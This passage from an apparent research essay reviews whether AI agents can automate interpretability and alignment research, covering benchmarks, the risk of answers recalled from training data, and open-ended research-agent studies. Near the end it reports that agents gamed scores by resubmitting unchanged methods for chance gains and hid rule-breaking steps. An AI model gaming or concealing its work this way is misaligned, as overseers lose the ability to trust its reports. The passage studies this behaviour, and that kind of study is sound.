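Always choosing the most common label would have labeled 44% of the components correctly, so the agents learned something about them. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best average score was only 0.59. Two language models graded each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. On a sample, these grades agreed well with human grades.

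Most of the agents' problems came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that nearly always ran, but its tests often covered only part of the claim. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape.

We give less weight to the scores for identifying the task, because an agent can sometimes guess the task from the examples. Without the testing stage, Gemini's score fell only from 83% to 69%. The researchers also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did with the same model, but it intervened on only 15 of the networks and never loaded four of them.

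The agents also had considerable help. People had already found the relevant components (whole attention heads or whole MLPs, about two per network on average) and supplied the procedure and a library of tools. An agent could score well on the mainline model by saying that the MLP multiplies waves, without explaining how the neurons do it. Human researchers didn't work that out until December 2024.

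Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully correct on 8 of the 10 components, GPT-5.4 on 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 1. Gemini had the best descriptions on the small networks, so success there may not carry over to a network that learned from ordinary text. (With only one circuit, the ranking could also be an accident.)

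Some automation doesn't need an agent. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues) describes a method that converts a small recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, into a finite state machine and produces Python code for the algorithm the network learned. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 solved 30 in total.

### Published answers make a weak test

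The Clock algorithm was published in 2022, so the training data of any recent language model probably includes descriptions of it. An agent that reports finding the algorithm in the mainline model might only be recalling it from training.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* how hard this is to notice. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, re-analysed six circuits that human researchers had already described, and its explanations often matched the published ones. One of these circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed individual attention heads and their roles.

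This hadn't been obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave imperfect answers. The researchers then mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance hardly changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then dropped substantially. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but memory or guesswork may have helped it compensate for the scrambled results.

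The agent made about 14 tool calls per component but did no better overall than a single request to the same model with a fixed set of results. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) found in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* that repeated testing improved on one-shot explanations, but their explanations covered individual features and neurons rather than whole algorithms.

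Published answers can also be wrong. One paper described an attention head as attending to the previous word. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the paper would have lost marks for correctly disagreeing with it.

A better test would use networks that nobody has fully explained, so that an agent would have no complete answer to copy. *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, includes such networks. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and one family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters, about 1/500 as many as the mainline model,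 and still can't fully explain it.

### Grokking experiments and reading weights

Agents have run experiments on grokking, but mostly to study how quickly networks generalize. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated system that was given working code for training transformers on modular arithmetic. Using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, the system turned 51 ideas into 25 complete papers for about $250. *All You Need Is Momentum* (2026), a self-published manuscript by Claude, reports 131 experiments on addition modulo 97, starting from a transformer that took 5,000 steps to generalize. This research uses the right networks, but it varies how they are trained and doesn't recover the algorithms they learn.

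Newer models can also learn a lot from a network's weights without running it. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes ten tasks of this kind, such as identifying the environment in which a small network was trained. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 out of 1 on them, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. In another part of the benchmark, agents had to distinguish impossible edits to a network from edits that were possible but difficult. The Claude models did no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored lower than they did.

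Identifying what a network does is easier than explaining how it does it, and an agent may be able to identify it by a shortcut. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studied a model that could not run code and concluded that it used "local arithmetic plus priors" instead of tracing the calculation through the weights. Agents with numerical tools may do better, but a correct answer alone doesn't show that they traced the calculation.

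### Open questions and fixed targets

Two broader studies give very different impressions of research agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both of the resulting papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

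The agents proposed directions much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have made them harsher, but the scores were not close to acceptance.

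Reverse-engineering a small network is a narrower task, because the network is fixed and, for modular addition, an agent could test every input. Some of the same weaknesses would still matter. Nanda studied one network for a week and a half before its algorithm became clear, and an agent that lowered its ambitions after ten hours might have settled for reporting periodic patterns.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a clearer target. The agents, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes, and then a separate program scored the model on several benchmarks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

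The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

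Short runs made this kind of search possible, and runs on small arithmetic networks are even shorter, but no score measures whether an explanation of these networks is correct. The nearest substitute is to replace part of the network with the proposed formula and measure the loss. Chughtai and colleagues' account of networks trained on permutations did well on this test, yet later researchers rejected its description of the neurons. An agent trying only to improve that score would have had little reason to look for a better explanation.

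Agents may also game their scores. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better result by chance, and others hid steps that broke the rules.

### Checking the explanations

If people still have to check the explanations, the possible speed-up is much smaller. Suppose 20 of the 100 hours of analysis are checking that only a person can do. Making the other 80 hours ten times faster cuts the project from 101 hours to 29. Even if those 80 hours took no time, the project would still take 21 hours, a speed-up of less than five times.

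We don't know the real share, but careful checking can take a long time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed reviewers who knew the question well and could spend days reviewing it. Agents could also make the problem worse by producing explanations faster than people can read them.

Part of the checking can be automated. Tan's MechEvalAgent checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings generalize. This should catch careless work, but an agent can follow its plan, get repeatable results, and still explain them wrongly. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* distinguishes agents that build software from agents that run experiments, whose product is a conclusion. A false conclusion may look just like a true one, without the error message that broken software often produces.

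Haklay and colleagues used a check that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. By this measure, the groups of heads that human experts had identified were more coherent than the agent's average grouping in all five circuits tested. The test can show that heads belong together, but not whether the agent has described their job correctly.

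For small arithmetic networks, the accuracy bounds of Wu and colleagues come closer to what an agent would need, because a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee. But someone must first turn each explanation into a program that computes the bound. If agents learned to do that well, much of the checking could take as few resources as the training runs.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that without such a check, automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving everyone confident in a wrong result. That risk is lower for a network small enough to test on every input, but the dispute over permutations shows that it remains.

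Someone also has to decide whether an explanation is worth having. In his self-review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says he chose, partly by accident, a problem that people already cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability. An agent could explain many arithmetic networks without finding another problem like that. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were poor at judging when their work was good enough to publish, so for now people would probably have to make this decision too.
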